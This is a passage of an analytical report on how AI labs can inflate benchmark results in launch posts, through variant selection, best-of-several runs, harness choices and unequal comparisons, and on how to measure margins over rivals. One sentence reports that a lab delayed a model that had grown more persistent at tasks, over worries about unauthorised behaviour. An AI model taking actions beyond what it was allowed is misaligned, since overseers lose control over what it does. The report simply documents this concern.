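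Most of a large gain may be real in this sense. Suppose luck spreads the variants' scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, and real differences in what voters like spread them with a standard deviation of 15. The combined standard deviation is √(5² + 15²) ≈ 15.8 points, so the best of 27 variants would score about 32 points above the average. Luck accounts for 5² / (5² + 15²), or a tenth, of that lead, which is about 3 points. The other 29 would remain however many new votes were collected. Customers may not benefit, though, since their preferences may differ from those of the people who vote on the site.

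Building the variants costs money, but the site's visitors test them for free. The lab also receives the visitors' prompts, which it can use to train its next model for the test. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The published leaderboard doesn't show how many variants a lab tried, but Singh and colleagues suggest an indirect sign. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it with another model the next day. Developing a model takes longer than a day, so they inferred that the companies were testing several at once. That seems likely, but it doesn't show that Google picked the winner by its Arena score. Google may instead have had a finished model ready and released it when a rival moved ahead, which would be release selection.

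The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several variants before a release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out its rules as of April, it marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. This corrects for lucky scores in testing, but not for any advantage from choosing the variant that voters like best. It also can't change a launch post that the lab has already published.

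### Repeating runs

A lab can run most benchmarks itself as often as it likes, without a private testing arrangement. A model's output is usually partly random, so its score varies slightly between runs.

Imagine a model that takes GPQA Diamond. It always answers 148 of the 198 questions correctly and always gets 10 wrong. On the remaining 40 it has an even chance. It averages 168 correct answers, or about 85%, and the standard deviation from run to run is

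√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 198 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. This is smaller than the 2.5-point standard error for a model at this level, which also includes the luck of which questions are on the test. On MMLU, with about 16,000 questions and the same proportions, the run-to-run figure is only 0.18 points. The table shows the expected gain from reporting the best run.

| Runs | Multiplier | Gain on GPQA Diamond | Gain on MMLU |
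|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 0.10 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 points | 0.21 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 points | 0.27 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.2 points | 0.35 points |

A lab that only wants to beat a rival can stop running the benchmark as soon as it gets a high enough score. If the imaginary model's average on GPQA Diamond is half a point below the rival's score, each run has about a 38% chance of reaching that score, and five runs have about a 91% chance of reaching it at least once. If the model's average is 3 points below, the chance over five runs is only about 14%. Repeated runs therefore mainly help close small gaps, just as borrowing from next year's profit is worthwhile only for a firm that is slightly short of its target.

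Another run of a short multiple-choice test costs very little. A run costs much more on benchmarks where the model works for hours on each task, and these often have few tasks, so luck affects each score more. A reader of the launch table can't tell how many runs the lab discarded. An independent tester would get a lower score on average, but on GPQA Diamond the difference would be too small to prove anything about a single model. The honest alternative is to publish the average of all the runs.

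### Choosing the harness and the effort setting

Changing the harness can move a score much further than rerunning the test. Messing reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether models can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, for 17 models and six harnesses. A harness may help every model, or it may suit some models better than others. Messing estimated the standard deviation of this second effect at 3.5 points. If this effect roughly follows a bell curve, a lab that tried six harnesses and reported the best one for its own model would gain about 1.27 × 3.5 ≈ 4.4 points on a rival that used only one. When Messing allowed for these differences between harnesses, the margins of error overlapped for all 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

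Some benchmarks also use a language model to mark the answers, and the lab may be able to choose which model. Messing estimated the effect of replacing Arena's human voters with a single model and a single prompt. The gain from reporting the best of 27 entries would be 41 points instead of 10 at the number of votes typical of a launch. Unlike the luck in human voting, which more votes reduce, a single model's biases remain however many answers it marks. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the estimated gain to 7 points.

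How a lab runs its rivals' models matters just as much. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an account of Epoch AI's research, describes tests of the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 companies that host it. Its score on GPQA Diamond was around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst, because of problems such as cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings. A lab that tested GLM-4.6 through a bad host would publish a score to beat that was far too low, perhaps without realising it.

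Effort settings can make a comparison unequal even when every figure is labeled accurately. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, using a prompt that told the model to reason step by step. Chan pointed out that rival models were tested without that prompt, and that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as they did. This reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the method used for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it.

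xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The post used a method called "cons@64", in which the model answers each question 64 times and submits its most common answer. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing this score with 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, which had only one attempt at each question. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, Grok 3 scored 77.3% with one attempt and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%. When both models had one attempt, Grok 3 trailed o3-mini by 9.3 points instead of leading by 6.7.

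Taking the most common of 64 answers is different from reporting the best of 64 runs, because the lab can only choose the best run if it knows which answers are correct. A customer can find the most common answer without knowing the correct one, and so could use the method on a real problem and get better answers, for about 64 times the computation. The 93.3% was a genuine result, but it wasn't comparable with o3-mini's score.

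Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was copying OpenAI's approach. If so, xAI had some reason to think the method acceptable, but the comparison was still unequal. It may also have been unnecessary, since *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on the previous year's AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

These choices mostly require engineers' time and computation. Outsiders can sometimes see them. For example, xAI also published the single-attempt scores, so an OpenAI employee could compare the figures. A harness is harder to check unless the lab releases it, because a short description leaves out many details that affect the score.

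### Testing a version that is not for sale

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that "an experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on LMArena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta hadn't released the tested version to the public, and that Meta's materials described it as "optimized for conversationality".

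Interconnects' *Llama 4* recounts that many users had already found that the model behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even when they followed Meta's recommended instructions. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. It published more than 2,000 of the match-ups and added the public version to the site, according to the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd a week after the launch. The customised version had ranked second, but The Decoder cautioned that the differences in rating between models are often marginal.

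Meta had disclosed the substitution, but in a place where even specialists missed it. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me", since nobody outside Meta could use the model that got it. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and The Verge noted that Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that its leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the final stages of training. It came from an anonymous post quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, and the poster claimed to have resigned over it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called the claim that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true". VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* includes more of his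 statement, which attributed the models' uneven quality to hosting services that hadn't yet got them working properly. Nobody appears to have verified the anonymous claim.

On leaving Meta, Yann LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which suggests that LMArena was not the only benchmark affected. This isn't evidence that Meta trained on test questions, so LeCun's account and Al-Dahle's denial could both be true.

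A lab can use a different model for each benchmark and report the best score on every row of the launch table, although no single model may achieve them all. This takes little extra work if the lab has already built the variants, but it would damage the lab's reputation if people found out. Independent testers can detect it fairly easily once they have the public model, because their scores will be lower. Detecting it is harder when only the lab can run the tested version, as with the higher of OpenAI's two cybersecurity scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

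A lab may also have an innocent reason for releasing a different version from the one it tested. xAI said that an early version of Grok 3 had topped the Arena leaderboard under the codename "chocolate", and that the model was still in training at launch. The released model might have been better than the one voters saw. Arena now requires a company that wants a score before the public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

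### Deliberate choices and ordinary tuning

Developers often reach a favourable score without trying to manage it. Suppose a new model does surprisingly badly on a coding test. The engineers look for a fault, find that the test harness cuts off long answers, and fix it. If the model had done surprisingly well, they might not have looked. Each correction is legitimate, but the team has searched harder for errors that lower the score than for errors that raise it.

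An error that raises a score can also get published, as happened with the coding model IQuest-Coder. It beat much larger models on SWE-bench, but the test environment was apparently misconfigured and contained each software project's later history, including the fixes. The model read the solutions there. The Decoder's account of Epoch AI's research describes this as a faulty setup, but the result still attracted a lot of attention in the days after the release.

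Technical problems can also limit which tasks a lab reports. For two of its models, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Chan warned that exaggerated claims aren't necessarily deliberate, because it is difficult to know how well a model performs. Branford and Kraft similarly argue that benchmarking as a whole can do harm through individually defensible practices, without explicit wrongdoing.

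Contests have the same problem. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) defines "benchmark hacking" as tuning an entry to a contest's rules by trial and error without properly solving the underlying problem. Contestants competing for a prize on a fixed dataset have reason to keep adjusting their settings and resubmitting. The organisers want a method that will work on future problems, but reviewing thousands of entries to find one is expensive. A model launch usually has no organiser, and the lab decides how many attempts to make.

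It would help to know whether a lab's choices depend on its rival's score. OpenAI notes that its figures for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort." This fixed rule raises the score whether Astra is ahead or behind, so there is no particular reason to expect more narrow wins than narrow losses. A lab that made extra attempts only when it was slightly behind, and stopped once it was ahead, would produce a jump at zero in the distribution of score differences.

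The two best-known disputes show that labs have published favourable comparisons, but neither shows a lab adjusting a score until it just passed a rival's. Meta's experimental model finished just below the leader, and the extra attempts took Grok 3 from well behind o3-mini to well ahead of it.

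## Collecting the scores and measuring the margin over a rival

To find out whether labs' scores cluster just above their rivals', a researcher has to collect margins by hand from launch posts. The hard part is deciding what counts as a rival and which of several published scores to use, because either choice can turn a narrow lead into a narrow deficit. The researcher should therefore set the rules for both before seeing the margins.

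Each observation is one model's score on one benchmark at one launch. Labs often launch several sizes of a model together, and only the main version should count. OpenAI launched GPT-5 alongside the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which trailed the best rival by 3.5 and 19.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of the bug-fixing test. OpenAI built those smaller models to be cheap, so including them would add deficits that the company had no particular reason to avoid.

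### Which score to beat

The best main threshold is the highest score any other lab had published by launch day for a publicly available model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified at its launch on 7 August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported 74.5% two days earlier, so GPT-5's margin was 0.4 percentage points.

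Customers see the best rival in the lab's own launch table, but using that rival as the main threshold would let the lab decide which of its margins count. OpenAI's post for developers compared GPT-5 only with other OpenAI models, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) did the same for GPT-5.2. A dataset built from launch tables would therefore miss that GPT-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified. According to the press report *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, OpenAI did show reporters some comparisons with rivals at a briefing. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.5 by 55.6% to 52.0%. The researcher should still record the lab's chosen rival alongside the main threshold.

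The lab's previous model corresponds to last year's earnings. GPT-5 beat OpenAI's o3 by 5.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Labs rarely launch a model that is worse than the one it replaces, so narrow deficits against the previous model would be uncommon even if nobody managed a score. Still, OpenAI published a result showing that GPT-5 trailed o3 by 2.2 points on a test of airline customer service.

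A human baseline would be a fixed threshold, like zero profit, but few benchmarks have one, and the result can depend on how the lab counts. On GDPval, expert judges compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons but clearly won only 49.8%. If the threshold is 50%, the model is 20.9 points above it when ties count as wins and 0.2 points below it when they don't.

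Using the best public rival's score as the threshold has drawbacks too. The two labs may have used different harnesses, and a rival can raise the threshold too late for the launching lab to react. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.1, the best rival score was 72.7%, from its Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 would have led by 2.2 points. OpenAI could hardly have retrained GPT-5 in the two days between the Opus 4.1 launch and its own, although it could have rerun the test or changed the prompt. The researcher should therefore record the rival's launch date as well as its score.

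### Where to find the launches

*Benchmarking-Cultures-25*, the dataset behind the study by Baack and colleagues, is a good starting list of launches. It covers 139 model releases from 11 developers, including the largest American and Chinese labs. But none of its 44 fields contains a score. The table linking models to benchmarks shows only which benchmarks each launch featured and what ability the lab said they measured.

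The scores should be easy to find, however. Baack and colleagues counted a benchmark only if the lab named it and gave a result in a main table or figure, and they list the web address and date of each launch post. A researcher can copy the numbers from the 112 releases that featured at least one benchmark. The dataset leaves out technical reports and model cards, the longer documents that labs publish alongside a launch, so this approach would miss scores that appear only there.

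Most of the 231 benchmarks offer no rival score to beat, because 146 of them were each used by only one developer. The percentages that Baack and colleagues report imply that, of the other 85, about 30 were used by two developers, 23 by three, 11 by four and 21 by five or more. Even on a shared benchmark, the first lab to report a score usually has no rival score to compare it with, though it can test its rivals' models itself, as OpenAI did for HealthBench Professional.

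It makes sense to start with the roughly 21 benchmarks that have at least five users, though even these vary a lot in how often they appear. The most common, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the launch posts, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%.

### What to write down

For each observation, the researcher fills in a coding sheet for the lab's model and for its rival. The table shows the entries for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified.

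| Field | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | 7 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 |
| Reported score | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| Tasks used | 477 of 500 | All 500 |
| Effort setting | High | No extended thinking |
| Harness | Extra prompt urging the model to check its solutions | Two tools, for running commands and editing files |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Source of the score | OpenAI's launch post | Anthropic's launch post |
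| Later version | 72.8% on all 500 tasks, September 2025 | — |

The source matters because press reports don't always use the most comparable score. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten runs. Kellogg's (2025) description of the launch chart also lists 82.0% with extra parallel computation. SiliconANGLE (2025) compared the 82% with 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, a lead of 7.5 points. The chart gives parallel scores only for Anthropic's models, so 77.2% is the fairer figure. The highest score a rival had published was 74.9%, which OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August, so the margin is 2.3 points.

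If the launching lab has rerun a rival's model, the sheet should record both the lab's figure and the one the rival published. It should also record whether the lab tested the version it sells. OpenAI notes that it tested GPT-5.2 in a research environment, whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

Benchmarks and web pages also change. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 post that some of its figures for Humanity's Last Exam differ from those in an earlier post because the earlier ones came from a former version of the test. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes to its version of the benchmark. A major upgrade in February 2026 raised models' scores significantly, so Epoch AI gave it a new version number and retested key models. A launch post may change without a log, so the researcher should save a dated copy.

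### GPT-5's missing tasks

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they didn't run reliably on its systems. If GPT-5 would have failed all 23, its score on the full benchmark would be

0.749 × 477 / 500 ≈ 71.5%

and if it would have passed all of them,

(0.749 × 477 + 23) / 500 ≈ 76.1%

The margin over Opus 4.1's 74.5% could therefore be anywhere from −3.0 to +1.6 points, so the published lead of 0.4 points doesn't show which model would have done better on all 500 tasks.

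OpenAI probably didn't leave out the tasks to beat Opus 4.1, because it had also left out 23 tasks for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, almost four months earlier. It said then that GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures. The GPT-5 post lists the missing tasks but doesn't give such a lower bound.

In September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) said that OpenAI had fixed the problem and now used all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reported GPT-5's new score as 72.8%. That is 1.7 points below Opus 4.1, so GPT-5's margin went from positive to negative.

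If OpenAI changed nothing else, the new score implies that GPT-5 solved only about 7 of the 23 missing tasks, since 72.8% of 500 is 364 and 74.9% of 477 is about 357. Those tasks may be harder than the rest. OpenAI may also have used a different prompt or had slightly worse luck. Leaving out tasks often changes a score much less. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks from its tests and calculated that dropping them would lower GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

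For the main dataset, the researcher should use 74.9%, because OpenAI chose to publish that score when it launched the model. The 72.8% belongs in the column for later versions, and the researcher should check any result with both scores.

### Scores that one run cannot produce

OpenAI probably averaged several runs to get GPT-5's score of 74.9%, because no whole number of solved tasks out of 477 gives that figure. Solving 357 tasks gives 74.84%, which rounds to 74.8%, and solving 358 gives 75.05%, which rounds to 75.1%. Two runs would be enough to produce 74.9% if GPT-5 solved 357 tasks in one and 358 in the other.

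This is mildly reassuring. A lab that reports the best of several runs is reporting a single run, so its score has to match a whole number of tasks. OpenAI could still have chosen a favourable prompt. It gave GPT-5 a short instruction to verify its solutions thoroughly but didn't give it to o3, saying that o3 hadn't benefited from it.

The GPT-5 post gives SWE-bench Verified scores for seven OpenAI models, and five of them are impossible for a single run of 477 tasks. A single run of that size can produce only about 48% of the scores from 0 to 100 with one decimal place, so an average of several runs would land on an impossible score about half the time. Five out of seven suggests that OpenAI routinely averages its runs.

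When all 500 tasks are used, each is worth 0.2 points, so a single run's score must have an even digit after the decimal point. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent leaderboard, lists 88 scores on the full benchmark, and all fit this pattern. Opus 4.1's 74.5% would require 372.5 solved tasks, so Anthropic probably averaged its runs too.

The check can rule out a single run but can't confirm one, because a score that one run could produce might also be the best of many or an average. For example, Anthropic averaged Sonnet 4.5's score over ten runs and reported 77.2%, which is exactly what a single run with 386 solved tasks would give.

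### Choosing a scale

The simplest scale for margins is percentage points. Labs report scores this way in their launch tables, so a lab trying to edge past a rival would be aiming for a lead in percentage points. But a one-point lead means less on a benchmark with few questions than on one with many.

Dividing each margin by its sampling error deals with this. If we treat the results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 as independent, the standard error of the difference is

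√( 0.749 × 0.251 / 477 + 0.745 × 0.255 / 500 ) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points, which makes the lead of 0.4 points about 0.14 standard errors. The true error is probably smaller, because the models attempted mostly the same tasks. A researcher would need task-by-task results from both labs to calculate it properly. Dividing can also create a false pile-up at zero, as the dispute over scaled earnings showed.

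A point also means more near the top of the scale. Going from 75% to 76% removes one in 25 of a model's errors, whereas going from 96% to 97% removes one in four. Log-odds take account of this by replacing a score *p* with

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

On the log-odds scale, going from 75% to 76% is an increase of 0.054, and going from 96% to 97% is an increase of 0.298, more than five times as much. This difference matters more as models improve. By September 2026 the three best scores on Vals AI's leaderboard were 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. But the scale fails for a perfect score, such as GPT-5.2's 100% on the 2025 AIME, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

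The choice among the three scales can't turn a lead into a deficit, but it can change how tightly the margins bunch around zero. Percentage points should be the main scale, with margins measured in units of sampling error as a check and log-odds as a further check on benchmarks where scores exceed about 90%.

### A first set of margins

The next table applies these rules to 12 launches, using launch-day SWE-bench Verified scores without parallel computation. Most rival scores come from the labs' posts and Kellogg's list. Samaa TV gives the scores of GPT-4.1's rivals, and Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1*, gives the score for Claude Opus 4. R&D World lists the scores that Google and Anthropic reported for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

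| Launch | Score | Best rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 54.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.8 | −9.2 |
| o3, April 2025 | 69.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.8 | +5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 72.5 | o3, 69.1 | +3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 72.7 | o3, 69.1 | +3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 74.5 | o3, 69.1 | +5.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 74.9 | Claude Opus 4.1, 74.5 | +0.4 |
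| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | 74.5 | Claude Opus 4.1, 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 77.2 | GPT-5, 74.9 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 76.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 76.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 80.9 | GPT-5.1, 76.3 | +4.6 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 80.0 | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9 | −0.9 |

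Press comparisons may leave out a rival, such as a specialised coding model released a few days earlier. Adding a better rival would lower the margin, so the leads in the table are upper limits. Journalists can also misidentify the leader. McKay, in *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1*, wrote that o3 had held the top spot since April, although Claude Opus 4 had already scored 72.5%. This error doesn't affect the margin, because o3 was still the best model from another lab.

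In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the benchmark because many of its tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. A dataset covering 2026 will therefore need other benchmarks.

The table below adds 11 margins on three other benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Brackets show the model's score, then its best rival's. GPT-6 Astra's margins compare it with the best rival in its own launch table.

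| Launch | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | +3.8 (91.9, 88.1) | +11.8 (37.5, 25.7) | +13.5 (31.1, 17.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | −4.9 (87.0, 91.9) | −12.3 (25.2, 37.5) | +6.5 (37.6, 31.1) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | +0.5 (92.4, 91.9) | −3.0 (34.5, 37.5) | +15.3 (52.9, 37.6) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | +0.7 (96.0, 95.3) | −7.8 | — |

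These rows compare the standard version of each model and leave out slower, more expensive ones. Which lab was ahead on GPQA Diamond in December 2025 depends on that choice. GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Pro by 0.5 points but trailed Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower, more expensive version, by 1.4 points. OpenAI's counterpart to Deep Think, GPT-5.2 Pro, trailed it by 0.6 points.

Of the 23 margins, 14 are leads, eight are deficits and one is a tie. Seven are within a point of zero: three leads, three deficits and the tie. The pilot therefore shows no sign of a shortage of narrow deficits, but seven margins are far too few to rule one out. Two of the three narrow leads would also become deficits under a different rule. GPT-5's would if the September score were used, and GPT-5.2's would if Deep Think were the rival.

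The margins also depend on one another. Gemini 3 Pro's 91.9% on GPQA Diamond leads its own row and is the threshold in the next two, so an error in that score would affect three margins. The choice of benchmarks may matter too, because the pilot uses well-known tests, and journalists compare labs' scores on these even when the labs don't. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, claims it's the world's best coding model*, for example, pointed out that the model trailed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond. Narrow deficits may be harder to find on benchmarks that get less attention.

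## What honest reporting would look like

Published margins can cluster just above zero even if every score is accurate. If narrow leads and narrow deficits are equally common, but labs leave out half of the narrow deficits, the published margins will include two narrow leads for every narrow deficit. A better baseline than an even split would therefore account for which results labs publish, when they launch models, and how benchmarks limit the possible margins.

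### Results that never appear

Suppose labs' honest results include 100 narrow leads and 100 narrow deficits, and the labs withhold a share *h* of the deficits. The published ratio of narrow leads to narrow deficits is then

1 / (1 − *h*)

which is 2 when *h* is a half. To match the ratio of 2.3 that Dechow and colleagues found for small profits, labs would have to withhold about 57% of their narrow deficits.

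Labs could get the same ratio of narrow leads to narrow deficits by raising fewer scores than they would need to withhold, because each raised score removes a narrow deficit and adds a narrow lead. If there are equal numbers of each to begin with and labs raise a share *a* of the narrow deficits, the ratio is (1 + *a*) / (1 − *a*), which is 2 when *a* is a third. Starting from 100 of each, withholding half the deficits leaves 100 leads and 50 deficits, while raising a third of them leaves about 133 and 67. Raising scores should therefore produce more narrow leads than we would expect from the number of slightly larger leads, while withholding results should produce only a shortage of narrow deficits.

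Labs sometimes hold a model back because it compares badly. Rajan, Nair and Paul (2026) reported in *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports* that Meta postponed a model that had fallen short of its rivals' latest models. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the model beat Google's Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but couldn't match Gemini 3.0. Labs can also delay a launch for reasons unrelated to scores. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

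Holding back a whole model probably wouldn't create a jump at zero on any one benchmark. If a lab decides whether to launch a model based on its average margin over ten benchmarks, an extra point on one of them raises the average by only 0.1 points. A model half a point behind on that benchmark is almost as likely to launch as one half a point ahead. A jump would appear only if the launch decision depended on a single benchmark, or if the lab dropped individual rows from its launch table.

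Some labs publish results on which they trail. Meta's next launch was Muse Spark in April 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that, by Meta's own figures, the model scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta also reported a slight lead over GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Hard, a medical test.

Selective disclosure can be much more lopsided in academic research. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics. Among 76 papers claiming to be faster or use less computation than a standard numerical method, 80% mentioned the advantage in the abstract. In a random sample of 60 papers using a technique known to be slower, only 8% of abstracts mentioned the comparison. If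 labs published favourable and unfavourable results at those rates, they would report nearly ten narrow leads for every narrow deficit. Eight of the pilot's 23 margins were deficits, which suggests that labs are much less selective, at least on well-known benchmarks.

The same review found that 60 of the 76 papers used a weak baseline, such as an outdated method or one running at needlessly high accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim redid ten comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven of them. A lab creates a jump at zero if it switches to a weaker rival only when it narrowly trails the best one, whereas always comparing itself with the same weak rival raises all its margins and doesn't in itself create a jump.

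### Small leads in a close race

Frequent launches also make narrow leads common. If the best score on a benchmark rises by 12 points in a year and a new leader appears every month, the average lead is one point. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that four companies' best models were within 25 rating points of each other on Arena in March 2026. In the previous year's report, the top four were spread across about 97 points.

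Narrow deficits should also be common in a close race, unless the researcher's method of collecting data excludes them. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 rises in the top score on a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard during 2025, with a median of 0.8 points. A list of record scores contains no deficits, so anyone who collected margins only from announcements of new records would find a jump at zero, with no margins below it.

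Newer models also tend to be better than older ones. If margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.6 points and a new model leads by 2 points on average, there will be about 1.2 leads of under a point for every deficit of under a point. The frequency of margins would therefore rise gradually through zero, without a jump.

Choosing the best rival score as the threshold has the opposite effect, because the highest of several scores has probably benefited from luck. If three rivals are equally good and luck typically shifts each score by 1.4 points, the best score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. This would reduce the honest ratio to about 0.9.

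Some launches have few close results. The launch table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with at least one other lab's on ten benchmarks scored as percentages. Fable 5.2 leads on nine and trails by 2.5 points on the other, AutomationBench. The median margin is 6.4 points, and only one margin, a 0.9-point lead on a chart-reading test, is within a point of zero. A table like this provides very little evidence about narrow wins.

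### Ceilings and short tests

Because scores can't exceed 100%, a benchmark can compress leads more than deficits. Suppose the best rival scores 97%. A new model that makes half as many errors scores 98.5%, a lead of 1.5 points, while one that makes twice as many scores 94%, a deficit of 3 points. Even if both outcomes are equally likely, a chart of margins within 2 points of zero will show only leads. Measuring margins in log-odds largely removes this distortion, so it is a useful check on easy benchmarks.

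Many benchmarks may have this problem. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) judged nearly half of 60 text benchmarks to be saturated, meaning that scores are near the highest level seen and the top models can't be reliably told apart. Their index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error. But they deliberately reduce the effect of the number of questions by using its square root, so a 500-question benchmark counts as having about 22. At scores of around 75%, a gap of 6 points would then count as high saturation. The number of benchmarks whose top models really can't be reliably told apart could therefore be much lower.

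Labs may also stop reporting a benchmark when it gets too easy. R&D World (2026) listed SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.5%, 95.0% and 93.9% for three Anthropic models, but none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already given its reasons for dropping the benchmark, so the missing score isn't good evidence that OpenAI was hiding a result slightly below Anthropic's.

Researchers need to count ties separately from narrow leads, because short tests allow few distinct scores and so often produce ties. If two equally good models each solve about 70% of the 50 tasks in Tau2 Airline, a customer-service benchmark, and their results are independent, they tie about 8.7% of the time and each leads by exactly one task about 8.5% of the time. A researcher who counts ties as narrow leads will find 17.2% of comparisons on one side of zero and 8.5% on the other, the same 2-to-1 ratio that would appear if labs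 had withheld half of their narrow deficits.

### Why an honest lead shrinks

A model that leads has probably had some good luck, so its lead will tend to shrink when someone tests both models again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose true margins follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a lab observes a lead of 2 points, the expected true lead is

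2 × 3² / (3² + 2²) = 2 × 9/13 ≈ 1.4 points

There is also about a 20% chance that the model is really behind. For an observed lead of half a point, the expected true lead is 0.35 points and the chance that the model is really behind is 42%.

Deficits shrink towards zero in the same way. If labs published every result, the falls and rises would cancel out and the average margin would stay the same. If they published only leads, the average published lead would fall from 2.9 points to 2.0 on a retest. If the luck is split equally between the two scores, the lab's own score would fall by about 0.4 points and the rival's would rise by the same amount. An independent tester would then find that labs' own scores were slightly too high, even though nobody had altered them.

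The size of the fall depends on whether the retest uses new questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the randomness in a model's answers from the luck of which questions are on the test. Suppose these have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6 points, which combine to make 2. A retest on the same questions replaces only the first kind of luck, so the 2-point lead shrinks to

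2 × (3² + 1.6²) / 13 ≈ 1.8 points

Most retests do use the same public questions, so they can miss much of the luck in a score.

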